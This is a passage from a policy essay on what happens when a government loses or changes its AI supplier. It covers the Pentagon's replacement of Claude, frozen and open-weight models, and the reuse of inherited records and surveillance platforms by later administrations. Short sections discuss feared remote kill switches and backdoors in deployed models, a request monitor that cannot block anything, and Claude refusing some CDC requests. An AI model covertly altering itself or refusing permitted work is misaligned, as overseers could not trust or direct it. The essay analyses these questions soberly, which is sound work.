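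Sankar also said that the replacement had no operational impact, which understates the problems in the early months. An official told Reuters in March that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, and a contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Sankar and Michael both had reasons to call the change painless, since Palantir sells the platform and Michael had pressed the case against Anthropic. But even those who complained described doing the same work, such as querying large datasets, more slowly, and no one reported that the Pentagon had given up a function.

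Sankar's figures suggest how much capability survives. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four. The figures may overstate the gain, since they come from a company with a product to sell. They apply to the platform with any suitable model inside it, so the change of supplier made little difference to them.

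The software around a model can matter more than the model itself. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which by then offered ChatGPT and Grok. The official blamed the platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. A later government could remove those limits without getting a better model from any developer.

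The Pentagon retired a model and changed its main supplier but kept the function, so r, the yearly rate at which an agency gives up a capability, was close to zero in this episode. This supports the earlier warning against basing r on how long a model lasts.

The episode also weakened the position of every remaining supplier. The Pentagon had relied on a single model, and losing it hurt. Michael has since called that reliance a mistake and made having several models the first priority. Users building applications on Palantir's platform now choose among models. A supplier that withdrew today would have less leverage than the sole supplier had when it tried to use its position, because the other suppliers' models are already installed, approved and familiar to staff.

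### The dispute over remote control

Michael's case against Anthropic was at first based on a fear that it would interfere remotely. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, he warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought its limits had been crossed. He also warned of hidden "backdoors" and of "drift", meaning that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

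Anthropic told the appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no visibility into them, no technical control over them and no "kill switch", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic*. In sworn statements to the California court, it added that a deployed model does not degrade or change by itself. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy was purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

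The government offered no evidence against this account, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the point as conceded. Government lawyers instead argued more narrowly that a future version might contain a change Anthropic had made without approval, which testers would find hard to detect. The court answered that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it, so future versions did not justify an emergency measure. On 27 August, it ruled for Anthropic on most claims.

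The appeals judges took the worry about future versions more seriously. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas proposed setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He said the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's 25 September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which upheld the second designation largely because of Anthropic's limits on use. On the question of control, the court said the Pentagon needs new versions and cannot make do with systems "trapped in amber". One judge dissented, and in October Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

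Although the courts reached opposite results under different statutes, their descriptions of the technology are compatible. Anthropic had no control over the copy the Pentagon already had, but it could shape the next version or decline to provide it. The finding that Anthropic could not sabotage a military operation therefore also means that a supplier in this arrangement could not switch off a model it had already delivered if a bad government took over.

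This applies to models installed on classified systems belonging to the government or its contractors. If Anthropic had been running the model for the Pentagon as a cloud service, the fear of a shutdown would have been justified. Governments will presumably learn from this dispute to insist that they or a trusted contractor hold a copy of the model, at least for work they consider vital.

### How a frozen copy ages

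If a government keeps its copy of a model but the supplier provides nothing more, how much the copy loses depends on what it is compared with.

A frozen copy of a model quickly falls behind newer models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November 2026, five points above the previous best (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that pace continued, a copy frozen at 174 would still score 174 on the same tests, but it would trail the best model by 14 points after one year and by 70 after five.

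The difference matters because only some uses of AI are contests. A military that finds flaws in an enemy's networks, or defends its own, needs a model at least about as good as the enemy's, so a copy that is never updated loses value each month. The amber argument is strong for this kind of work, and the government has acted as if it accepted it. While the government was defending the ban in court, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and by April the NSA was reportedly already deploying it.

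An outdated copy of a model stays useful for sorting a population's records because that work mostly does not involve competing against anyone with a better model, and faster or cheaper computers may even let the copy finish sooner. A better model elsewhere does not protect the people whose messages the old one reads. A successor government bent on watching its opponents could therefore make do with a model too outdated for military use.

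A frozen copy does become less useful in some absolute ways. Its knowledge stops at the date of its training, so it will not recognise a party founded later or slang that has changed since. An agency can partly make up for this by including the missing facts in each request, because a model can use information it was not trained on. People who know the system is in use may learn which phrases it misreads, and nobody will retrain it to recognise them. Computers fail and the software around the model changes, so keeping an old copy running takes engineers. These problems would make the results worse over the years, but probably not useless, since a government looking for suspects can tolerate many errors if it does not care whom it harms.

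An agency that loses its supplier and cannot retrain the model also cannot change what the model refuses to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. An agency with a frozen copy and no supplier would have had to work around the refusals or change models. This offers modest reassurance to a supplier worried about successor governments, but only while the agency has no other model to use.

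### Open-weight models as a floor

Most governments will still have open-weight models to use after a supplier leaves. Once a developer has published such a model, no one can take it back, and a government can retrain it to suit its purposes. The best of these models sets the minimum that a government can do without a supplier, and that minimum rises whenever someone publishes a better one.

The minimum capability left to a government is already high. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest closed ones by some months. In early December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). At the recent pace of progress, a lag of six months, for example, would be about seven points on Epoch's index. A single index cannot show how a model would do on a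 given agency's records, and an open model may be weaker in a minority language or less reliable over a long task. For plain searching and summarising, though, a model a few months behind the best is likely to be good enough.

This limits how long a frozen copy is useful to a bad successor. Suppose a supplier leaves behind the best model of its day. With a six-month lag, open-weight models catch up with that copy about half a year later, and from then on it gives the government little that it could not download. The danger from the abandoned weights themselves is therefore mostly confined to those months. The lag also limits the effect of withdrawal, since a supplier that managed to remove its model would set the government back only to the level of the open ones. Both conclusions would weaken if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their models, or if the gap widened again.

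Some governments may be unable to run even the models that anyone can download. Running a large model for thousands of officials takes computers, electricity and engineers, and a small country may have to buy all of this from a cloud company that could refuse to sell. The United States does not have this problem, and the Pentagon already had Nemotron running alongside the commercial models by October. Downloaded weights also come without a platform for using them or records to search, so a government has to assemble both itself or inherit them from its predecessor.

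## Data collected under one government and used by the next

A government can download an AI model, but its agencies have to collect records such as home addresses from the population over decades, usually in exchange for something people want, such as health insurance or a tax refund. A successor government gets these records on its first day, along with the staff and software that keep them current. The more of the data pipeline its predecessors built, the less work it has to do before it can use the records for its own ends.

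### From collection to action

Government data can go through five steps: collection, storage, linking, analysis and action. Records from Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, have reportedly gone through all five since 2025.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicaid with the states, used to tell the public that it used patients' details only to run its health programmes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had its own policy against using those details to find and deport people. That policy dated from 2013 or earlier, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). In June 2025, five months into Donald Trump's second term, CMS began sharing the data with ICE. A formal agreement followed in July,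 covering nearly 80 million patients according to Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026).

The new government therefore didn't need to collect the data itself. Patients had already supplied their addresses, and officials had explicitly told them that immigration enforcement would not use the information, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*. The government also inherited a way to keep the addresses current, since patients report moves to stay insured. The institute warns that fear of enforcement may keep immigrant families, including their citizen members, away from health care. If it does, the records would become less complete each year.

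CMS stored the records on its own systems, so ICE could not search them until CMS sent a copy or granted access. Separate storage stops one agency from taking another's data on its own, but it gives little protection against a president who appoints the heads of both.

ICE then had to search CMS's files for the people it wanted. Linking two files means deciding which entries describe the same person. This is easy if both files contain the same identification number for each person, but error-prone if they share only names and dates of birth. A successor government inherits the numbers earlier governments assigned, but it has to write the matching rules and decide how many mistakes to accept.

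Analysis turns the linked records into a judgement, such as whom to look for first. ICE reportedly does this with ELITE, a Palantir app that draws on Medicaid data to map possible targets and gives each person's current address a "confidence score". A successor government that lacks such software can buy it. AI suppliers mostly sell tools for linking and analysis, so their products can put records to new use, even records collected before the companies existed.

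Acting on the results still requires officers, detention places and flights. A successor inherits some of these but has to fund the rest, which takes longer and is much more visible than changing a data policy.

### Why linking matters more than volume

Suppose ICE has a list of people with removal orders, but the addresses are five years old. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, has newer addresses but no list of removal orders. Joining the two files would help ICE far more than doubling the size of either, because it would produce a list of people to arrest and places to look for them.

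Each new database can be joined to every earlier one that shares an identifier with it. Ten such databases can be paired in 45 ways, and twenty in 190. Most of those pairs are useless, but a successor government needs only a few useful ones, and the officials who designed each database had no reason to consider how it might be combined with the others.

An advisory committee to the US health department saw this danger in the early 1970s. It warned in its report that officials could make a dossier by "combining bits and pieces of personal data from various records", but found that the technical structure for doing so did not yet exist, according to *The AI State is a Surveillance State* (Salvaggio, 2025). The committee's principles shaped the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how federal agencies share records.

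A 2025 exchange between the IRS and ICE shows how much depends on the identifier. ICE requested the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people and received 47,289, fewer than 4%. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that 90.3% of those matches came from comparing a name and a taxpayer number. The IRS has records on far more people than ICE asked about, but it could mostly find only those whose taxpayer number ICE already had.

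AI could make a shared ID number less necessary for linking a person's records across databases. Software has long been able to guess that two differently spelled names belong to one person, and a language model can also use clues such as an employer mentioned in a letter or a relative named on a form. It would make mistakes, and in a national database even a 1% error rate would affect a great many people.

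### Merging the agencies' databases

On 20 March 2025, Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos". It told agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, to remove rules that prevented sharing, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated aims of finding waste, fraud and duplicate work are respectable, because an agency that cannot check another's records may keep paying benefits to someone who has died or moved abroad. But once records are joined to find improper payments, officials can use them for other purposes too.

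The clearest example of a merger since then began with a separate order, about elections, signed five days later. It directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, and the Social Security Administration to help states check the citizenship of people registering to vote, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*. The two agencies rebuilt SAVE, a DHS system that benefit offices had used since the 1980s to check applicants' immigration status. The old system generally required a number that DHS had issued to an immigrant, which people born as citizens do not have. The new one accepts Social Security numbers, so it can check almost everybody, including people born as citizens, and it lets users search in bulk.

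On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the agencies had no statutory authority for the overhaul and had violated three federal laws, including the Privacy Act (NPR, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*, 2026). She cited testimony from Travis County, Texas, where a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship. Officials elsewhere had cancelled some valid registrations after voters did not answer follow-up letters. DHS's general counsel, James Percival, replied that the left was fighting to stop the government "from solving problems they insist do not exist" (The Washington Times, 2026).

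The federal appeals court in Washington has since upheld the ruling, finding that SAVE illegally discloses Social Security records, according to EPIC, a privacy group among the plaintiffs. EPIC also reports that DHS had meanwhile settled a suit by Florida and several other states by agreeing to maintain the new functions. Without the court's ruling, a later government that wanted to dismantle the merged system would first have had to get out of that agreement.

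### One app, three administrations

US Customs and Border Protection launched the mobile app CBP One in October 2020, near the end of Trump's first term, for tasks such as booking cargo inspections. From January 2023 the Biden administration used it to give asylum seekers appointments at the Mexican border, and more than 900,000 people had booked one by the end of 2024. Applicants submitted information including a photograph, their location and contact details.

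Trump ended the appointments on 20 January 2025. On 10 March his administration relaunched the app as CBP Home, with a function that let users tell the government they intended to leave the country. Phones with the old app could update to the new one automatically. DHS argued that Biden had used the app to admit people unlawfully, and said that those who left voluntarily might later be able to return legally. In April DHS emailed many of the people who had entered through appointments to say that their permission to stay was ending.

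This case closely fits the argument, because one elected government set up a way to contact a group of people and its elected successor used it for nearly the opposite purpose within two months. Some of the emails also reached US citizens, including an immigration lawyer. The emails are evidence that DHS reused contact details, but not that it used the app's photographs or location readings to find anyone.

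A contractor that considered only the government commissioning the app would have misjudged the app's future, even if it thought Biden's border policy was unlawful and saw the relaunch as an improvement.

### Tax and Medicaid records in court

Congress restricted access to tax records after the Watergate scandal, in which Richard Nixon's administration abused them. The IRS may give another agency some information for a non-tax criminal investigation, but only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in it. The agency's request must include the taxpayer's address.

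ICE first asked for 7.3 million addresses, and IRS lawyers concluded that the law did not permit it, according to a complaint filed by the Community Economic Development Center of SEMA (2026) and other groups. The agencies then made an agreement limited to criminal investigations, and ICE asked for 1.28 million addresses. The IRS's computers accepted a request if the address field contained any five- or nine-digit number, even if it was not a real postcode. Some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS sent all 47,289 results to one ICE employee.

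In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that the agreement itself was probably lawful, because the statute lets the IRS disclose addresses in answer to a valid request. The court rejected the argument that Congress had not meant to allow disclosure on a mass scale. On 8 September another panel of the same court upheld an order blocking the procedure actually used. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review", as quoted by Raymond (2026) in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. The government had argued that the order obstructed law enforcement, which Pillard called "a gripe with Congress, not the court". It had also argued that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of the data.

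A separate order, Talwani's (2026) *Memorandum & Order*, barred ICE on 5 February from viewing, copying or using the addresses it already has. The government appealed, and at a hearing on 7 October the judges repeatedly suggested that its reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. All these rulings are preliminary. For now, the courts have blocked the automated bulk linking of records, but the law still allows requests from real investigators with real addresses.

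The Medicaid data had weaker protection. In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria stopped ICE from using data from 20 states because the agencies had not explained their abrupt policy change. But he did not find the sharing categorically unlawful, and he allowed most of it after the agencies wrote an explanation. On 29 December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let ICE receive the addresses, phone numbers, birth dates, immigration status and Medicaid numbers of people living in the country unlawfully. A federal statute provides that such information "shall be made available" to DHS on request. The government had also argued that these people had little claim to keep the information private because they were already required to give much of it to DHS.

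That statute was already in force when officials were telling patients that their data was safe. The promise was a policy, so the new administration could drop it once it gave adequate reasons. Data on citizens and permanent residents stayed off limits, as did medical records. On 3 September 2026, Chhabria extended the protection to people with valid visas and told the two sides to agree on how to treat others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily (Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). The same month, a New York judge refused to block a wider plan to share aid recipients' details with DHS and other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

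### What survives deletion

It can be hard to confirm that an agency has deleted data it should not have. On 7 January 2026, soon after Chhabria's second order took effect, CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. ICE was supposed to delete it. In July the government admitted that CMS had accidentally sent the same dataset again (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*). ICE staff deleted the new copy, but a broader search a day later found that half a dozen users still had the January file. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that the agency had found "every possible variation of the file".

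ICE had also sent the file to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat. When the states asked about contractors' copies, the government said it had deleted the file from the chat, and it produced a transcript in which ICE staff apparently asked Palantir to delete it too. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset, which may well be true, but neither the states nor the judge can easily check. ICE found its own leftover copies only because a second error led it to search again.

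The government also says that nobody used the file from CMS's second transfer for law enforcement. If someone had, deleting the file would not have undone the result, because an officer who had looked up an address would still know it and might have written it in a case file that a search for the original dataset would not find. The appeals court in the tax case similarly said that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy", as quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

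Deleting data does not change the scores already calculated from it. Suppose software gives an address a score of 90% because the address appears in a health file, a vehicle register and a commercial database. If the agency deletes the health file, the score stays at 90% until someone recalculates it, which they can do correctly only if the system recorded which sources went into it. Many systems keep only the score, and staff may have copied it into other programs.

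Removing data from a trained model is harder still. During training, each record slightly changes the model's weights, and deleting the record afterwards does not change them back. The developer can retrain the model without the record, which is expensive, or use "unlearning" methods, which try to remove the record's influence but do not work reliably. Most models can reproduce some of their training text, especially passages that occurred often, but nobody could reliably look up addresses in one. Salvaggio's claim that any model trained on government data is itself a central repository of that data is therefore overstated for most models. The more practical risk is a model trained to predict, for example, which addresses are still current or which taxpayers are likely to lack legal status. Such a model keeps the useful pattern after the records are deleted, and officials can apply it to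 people who were never in the original files.

US regulators have already recognised this problem among companies. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete users' pictures and the face-recognition models it had trained on them. A supplier can write the same requirement into a government contract, but it first has to know which models the agency and its contractors trained.

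None of this applies to a model that only searches records and has never been trained on them. If the agency actually deletes the records, the model has nothing left to search except any logs of earlier questions and answers. A supplier that keeps government data out of training therefore makes later deletion much more effective.

### Three older cases

Writers who warn about inherited data often cite the Netherlands in the 1940s, the internment of Japanese Americans and the fall of Kabul, none of which involved a newly elected government taking over from another.

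In the Netherlands, the records passed to a new government through conquest. When Germany invaded in May 1940, every Dutch municipality had a card for each resident that included their religion. The occupiers still had to build much of the system they used to identify Jews. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Dutch officials compiled the lists and issued identity cards, and Jews' cards were later marked with a J. About 102,000 of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews (73%) were killed, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

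Scholars disagree about how much the registers explain that difference. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson have argued that population registration contributed to it. But the countries differed in other ways. A civilian administration under strong SS influence governed the Netherlands, while Belgium had a military one and France kept its own government at Vichy. Police in Paris also had a card file of Jews, yet most Jews in France survived. Marnix Croes found that survival rates varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although all used the same registration system, and put more weight on how fiercely the German security police hunted people in hiding. A uniform system cannot explain local differences, but it could have raised the death rate everywhere, which a comparison between municipalities would not detect. The registers almost certainly made the persecution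 easier, but nobody has established by how much.

The Dutch resistance also found that records are hard to destroy. In March 1943 a group set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but about 85% of the cards survived. Duplicates of identity-card records remained in The Hague, and in April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building that held them.

In the American census case, the same government collected the data and later used it in an emergency. Franklin Roosevelt was president during the 1940 census, and in February 1942 he authorised the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for areas as small as a city block, which helped the army plan the removal of more than 110,000 people. The counts did not include names, and the confidentiality law of the time did not forbid sharing them.

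In March 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war. Anderson and Seltzer later found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. This is good evidence that officials disclosed individual records, but not that the army used census names to round people up on the West Coast. For a supplier, the case shows that the same leaders may want different things after an attack, and that even anonymous totals can harm a small group whose members live close together.

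Afghanistan was also conquered, but by an insurgency. The United States and the Afghan republic had spent years recording fingerprints, iris scans and faces to identify insurgents, pay soldiers and issue identity cards. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. *MIT Technology Review* reported that one payroll system held about half a million records on soldiers and police, with some 40 kinds of information, including relatives' names and the elders who had vouched for each recruit. The Taliban also captured American handheld scanners. Such scanners can store records, and in 2022 German researchers who had bought used ones online found data on 2,632 people in one of them. But a captured scanner does not by itself give access to the main American database, which is in the United States.

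It is less clear how the Taliban used the biometric data they inherited. In 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban controlled several of the systems, and a former commander told it that his captors had scanned his eyes and taken his fingerprints. The United Nations mission documented at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces by mid-2023. No published evidence shows how many of those victims, if any, the Taliban found through biometric records. Neighbours, informers and paper personnel files could have identified many of them. The data was certainly within the Taliban's reach, and there are credible accounts of biometric checks, but this does not prove that they systematically searched the databases.

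## Surveillance platforms and the governments that inherited them

A successor can use inherited records only if its staff can search them. Agencies buy search software under fixed-term contracts, so a government can drop it every few years. Agencies usually renew, for reasons that have little to do with who is in power.

### Why agencies renew

In the United States, a government agency's software order often has a base period followed by option years. The agency can renew for each option year on terms it has already agreed to, without asking other companies to bid. Changing suppliers usually requires a new competition, and the losers may challenge the result. The new product also has to pass the kind of security review that slowed the Pentagon's replacement of Claude.

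As with Claude, staff have also got used to one product. Engineers have connected it to other databases and programs, and a replacement has to reproduce those connections, including any that nobody wrote down. Usually no official is responsible for ending the system. The office that manages it exists to keep it running, its users want more features, and new political appointees have their own priorities.

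Together these obstacles make up the switching cost, the money, time and lost work involved in replacing or removing a system. Suppose an agency pays $20 million a year for a platform, and moving to a rival would cost $50 million once. Over a five-year contract, the move adds $10 million a year, so the rival has to charge less than half the current price to save the agency money. The $50 million is invented, and agencies rarely publish a real figure. They do publish their reasons for not seeking other bids, which show how they see the problem.

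German police forces face the same difficulty. Verfassungsblog's *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (2026) observes that the forces' computer systems have grown complicated over many years, which makes a ready-made platform attractive. The police may then depend on the supplier, its technology and the structures that develop around both.

### ICE's case system

ICE has used the same case-management system under Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Trump again. It bought the system, Investigative Case Management (ICM), from Palantir in September 2014. ICE (2018) released the five-year contract in response to a freedom-of-information request. *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) puts the contract's value at $41 million and describes ICM as a system for tracking the personal and criminal records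 of immigrants, whether or not they were in the country legally.

The work continued through Trump's first term. Documents that the campaign group Mijente published in 2019 indicated that agents had used the system in an operation against relatives of children who had crossed the border alone. Biden campaigned against Trump's immigration policies, but his administration renewed the arrangement in September 2022 for another five years. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the renewal's potential value at signing as $95.9 million.

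Trump's second administration used that order, which Biden's officials had signed, to buy a new deportation platform. On 17 April 2025, less than three months after the inauguration, ICE commissioned a prototype called ImmigrationOS. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, it was to help officers choose and arrest the people they most wanted to remove, track in near real time who was leaving voluntarily, and speed up the logistics of deportation. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* (2025) explains that ICE was able to move quickly by adding the work to its existing ICM support contract.

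In September 2025 ICE awarded Palantir a further $29.9 million to support ImmigrationOS. The notice, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support*, describes Palantir as "the only source capable" of doing the work. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that ImmigrationOS is built on top of ICM, an older system. ICM serves Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that pursues crimes such as drug smuggling, while ImmigrationOS serves the branch that arrests and deports people. ICE was also planning to buy the next generation of ICM from Palantir without competition, according to Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone*.

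The potential value of the 2022 order has since risen by 66%, to $159.4 million. Averaged over five years, that is about $32 million a year, compared with $19 million when Biden's officials signed it and $8 million under the 2014 contract. These are maximum values, and the latest includes functions that ICM did not have before, so the increase does not measure the switching cost. The claim that only one company can do the work is better evidence that switching is difficult, though an agency that wants to buy quickly has an obvious motive to make that claim.

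In October 2026 *Wired* reported on newly unsealed court filings, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises. The filings allege that federal agents compiled dossiers on people who observed ICE operations and stored them in ICM. If the allegation is true, a system for tracking suspects now also holds records on some of the agency's critics. ICE could have kept such files in any database, but ICM was already installed and agents knew how to search it.

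### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, during Trump's first year in office, to use AI to label objects in drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over shortly afterwards and has been the main contractor since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Pentagon lost a supplier and perhaps some time, but the project continued, as it did later after the removal of Claude.

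Maven's uses expanded across administrations of both parties. Tom's Hardware reports that the military used it during the Kabul airlift in 2021 and to supply Ukrainian forces with target coordinates in 2022, both under Biden. Under Trump in 2026, it reportedly helped the military process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran. A supplier that agreed in 2017 to help analysts sort video would have been supporting a bombing campaign nine years later.

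In May 2024, Biden's Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million, without competition, according to HigherGov. A year later, Trump's Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million to $1.275 billion. DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025) explains that officials expected many more military users. The contract still ends in late May 2029, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*. The next president takes office in January 2029 and will inherit the contract with four months left.

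By the spring of 2026 Maven had more than 20,000 active users, about four times as many as two years earlier, and every regional command used it. The Army had also merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion. That maximum covers much else that the Army buys from the company, though people sometimes quote it as Maven's budget.

Maven is also becoming harder to end by neglect. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out plans to make Palantir's system a "program of record", a status that gives a project its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget. Feinberg expected this to provide stable funding. According to Palantir, an earlier part of Maven, at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, gained the same status in 2023. A program of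 record normally continues until somebody decides to cut it and argues with its users, whereas an experimental project ends if nobody finds money for it each year.

### How long agencies keep a function

The earlier arithmetic assumed a 10% yearly chance (r) that an agency gives up a function. ICM has run for 12 years and Maven for nine, which makes 21 system-years without a retirement. For an event that has not happened in n system-years, the rule 1/(n+2) puts r at about 4%. If the risk of a bad government is 2% a year, this lower r raises the chance that one arrives while the function is still in use from 17% to about 32%.

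This estimate is biased because both systems are well known only because they lasted, while agencies also abandon pilots that few people hear about. An r of 4% is therefore probably too low for everything a supplier might sell, but it may be about right for a product that becomes an agency's main tool.

Some governments do leave a platform. In June 2026 *Der Spiegel* reported that France was ending its work with Palantir. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2026) published a question to the state government that referred to this and asked what had stopped the state from building its own system. A state that replaces a foreign supplier with its own software has overcome the difficulty of switching, but its officials can still search the same records, and so can those of later governments.

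### FirstMile in Brazil

Brazil comes closest to a case of one government buying a surveillance tool and the next one abusing it. Its intelligence agency, ABIN, reportedly bought FirstMile, a tool that locates mobile phones, in late 2018, at the end of Michel Temer's presidency. Jair Bolsonaro took office on 1 January 2019, and the newspaper *O Globo* revealed the tool's existence in March 2023, after he had left.

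The fullest official account comes from Brazil's federal prosecution office, the Procuradoria-Geral da República (2026). It describes a clandestine group of intelligence officers and police on secondment that operated inside ABIN from mid-2019 until 2022, under the agency's director, Alexandre Ramagem. According to this account, the group monitored targets, partly with FirstMile, and used what it found to spread false stories about Bolsonaro's opponents. An earlier police account in A Gazeta do Acre (2024) adds that senior members tracked public officials and produced anonymous reports for the same purpose.

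In 2025 the federal police finished their investigation and formally accused 36 people. They named Bolsonaro and his son Carlos as the scheme's leaders, according to Correio Braziliense (2025). They did not include the former president among the 36 because he was already on trial for belonging to a criminal organisation, in the case over an attempted coup. Carlos Bolsonaro denied wrongdoing and said the investigation was meant to hurt him before an election, according to The Star's *Bolsonaro was main beneficiary in illegal surveillance scheme, Brazil police allege* (2025).

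The court judgments support the claim that Bolsonaro's circle used ABIN against its opponents, but they do not settle who misused FirstMile or how often. Prosecutors used much of the evidence in the coup cases, which ended in convictions for Bolsonaro, Ramagem and two other ABIN staff. They regard the diversion of the intelligence service as an important step in that plot. In June 2026 they had still not charged the remaining suspects, and they asked the Supreme Court to pass that part of the case to a lower court.

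The police found signs of irregularities in the purchase itself, so the trouble may have begun before Bolsonaro took over. And if ABIN signed at the end of 2018, Brazilians had already elected Bolsonaro that October, so the seller would not have needed statistics about future governments to know who would govern next.

The 36 also included Luiz Fernando Corrêa, who ran ABIN under Bolsonaro's successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Police had questioned him in April 2025 on suspicion of obstructing the inquiry, according to Congresso em Foco. They suspected him of protecting the agency rather than spying on the opposition. His case suggests that an agency may still try to hide past misuse after the president who ordered it has left office.

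### Pegasus after a change of government

Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone without its owner noticing and give the operator access to messages, files and the microphone. In Poland and Hungary, the governments that bought Pegasus misused it themselves, and their successors came to power promising to restore the rule of law.

Poland's anti-corruption bureau acquired the Pegasus spyware in 2017, under the Law and Justice party. Its targets included Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's election campaign in 2019. After Law and Justice lost power in December 2023, the new parliament opened an inquiry. In April 2024 the new prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, reported that Polish services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some were presumably legitimate targets, such as suspected spies.

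NSO reportedly ended Poland's Pegasus licence before Donald Tusk took office, so the Polish case provides little evidence of whether his government would have resisted using the spyware. It inherited the agencies and their files, and had to deal with the victims, but apparently had no working copy of Pegasus.

Hungary is a harder test, and it is still under way. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament on 12 April 2026, according to eucrim's *Hungary* (2026), ending 16 years of government by Viktor Orbán. IntelliNews reports that the Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36 had revealed the use of Pegasus in 2021. Magyar alleges that the intelligence services also used Candiru, another Israeli spyware product, against Tisza's computers, according to Daily News Hungary's *Spyware scandal deepens*. If the allegation is correct, Magyar, as prime minister, now controls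 the services that spied on his party.

In May, Magyar announced parliamentary committees on abuses under Orbán, according to Newsday (2026). *Magyar Purges Orbán-Era Spy Chiefs, Names Russia Hybrid Warfare Expert* (Panyi, 2026) reported that by mid-June Magyar had dismissed every Orbán-era head of an intelligence agency. Péter Buda, a former counterintelligence officer who had criticised the political use of the services, took over strategic oversight. He promised to stay only as long as the job remained free of party politics.

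On 4 December Magyar said that the intelligence service had sent parliament an interim report on how it was used politically under Orbán. According to B.T.'s *Magyar* (2026), the report describes surveillance of the opposition and government critics without any grounds. Veridica's *Viktor Orban ar fi folosit serviciile secrete maghiare în scopuri politice* adds that the services also gathered information on businesspeople and public figures. Magyar wants to rebuild the services completely.

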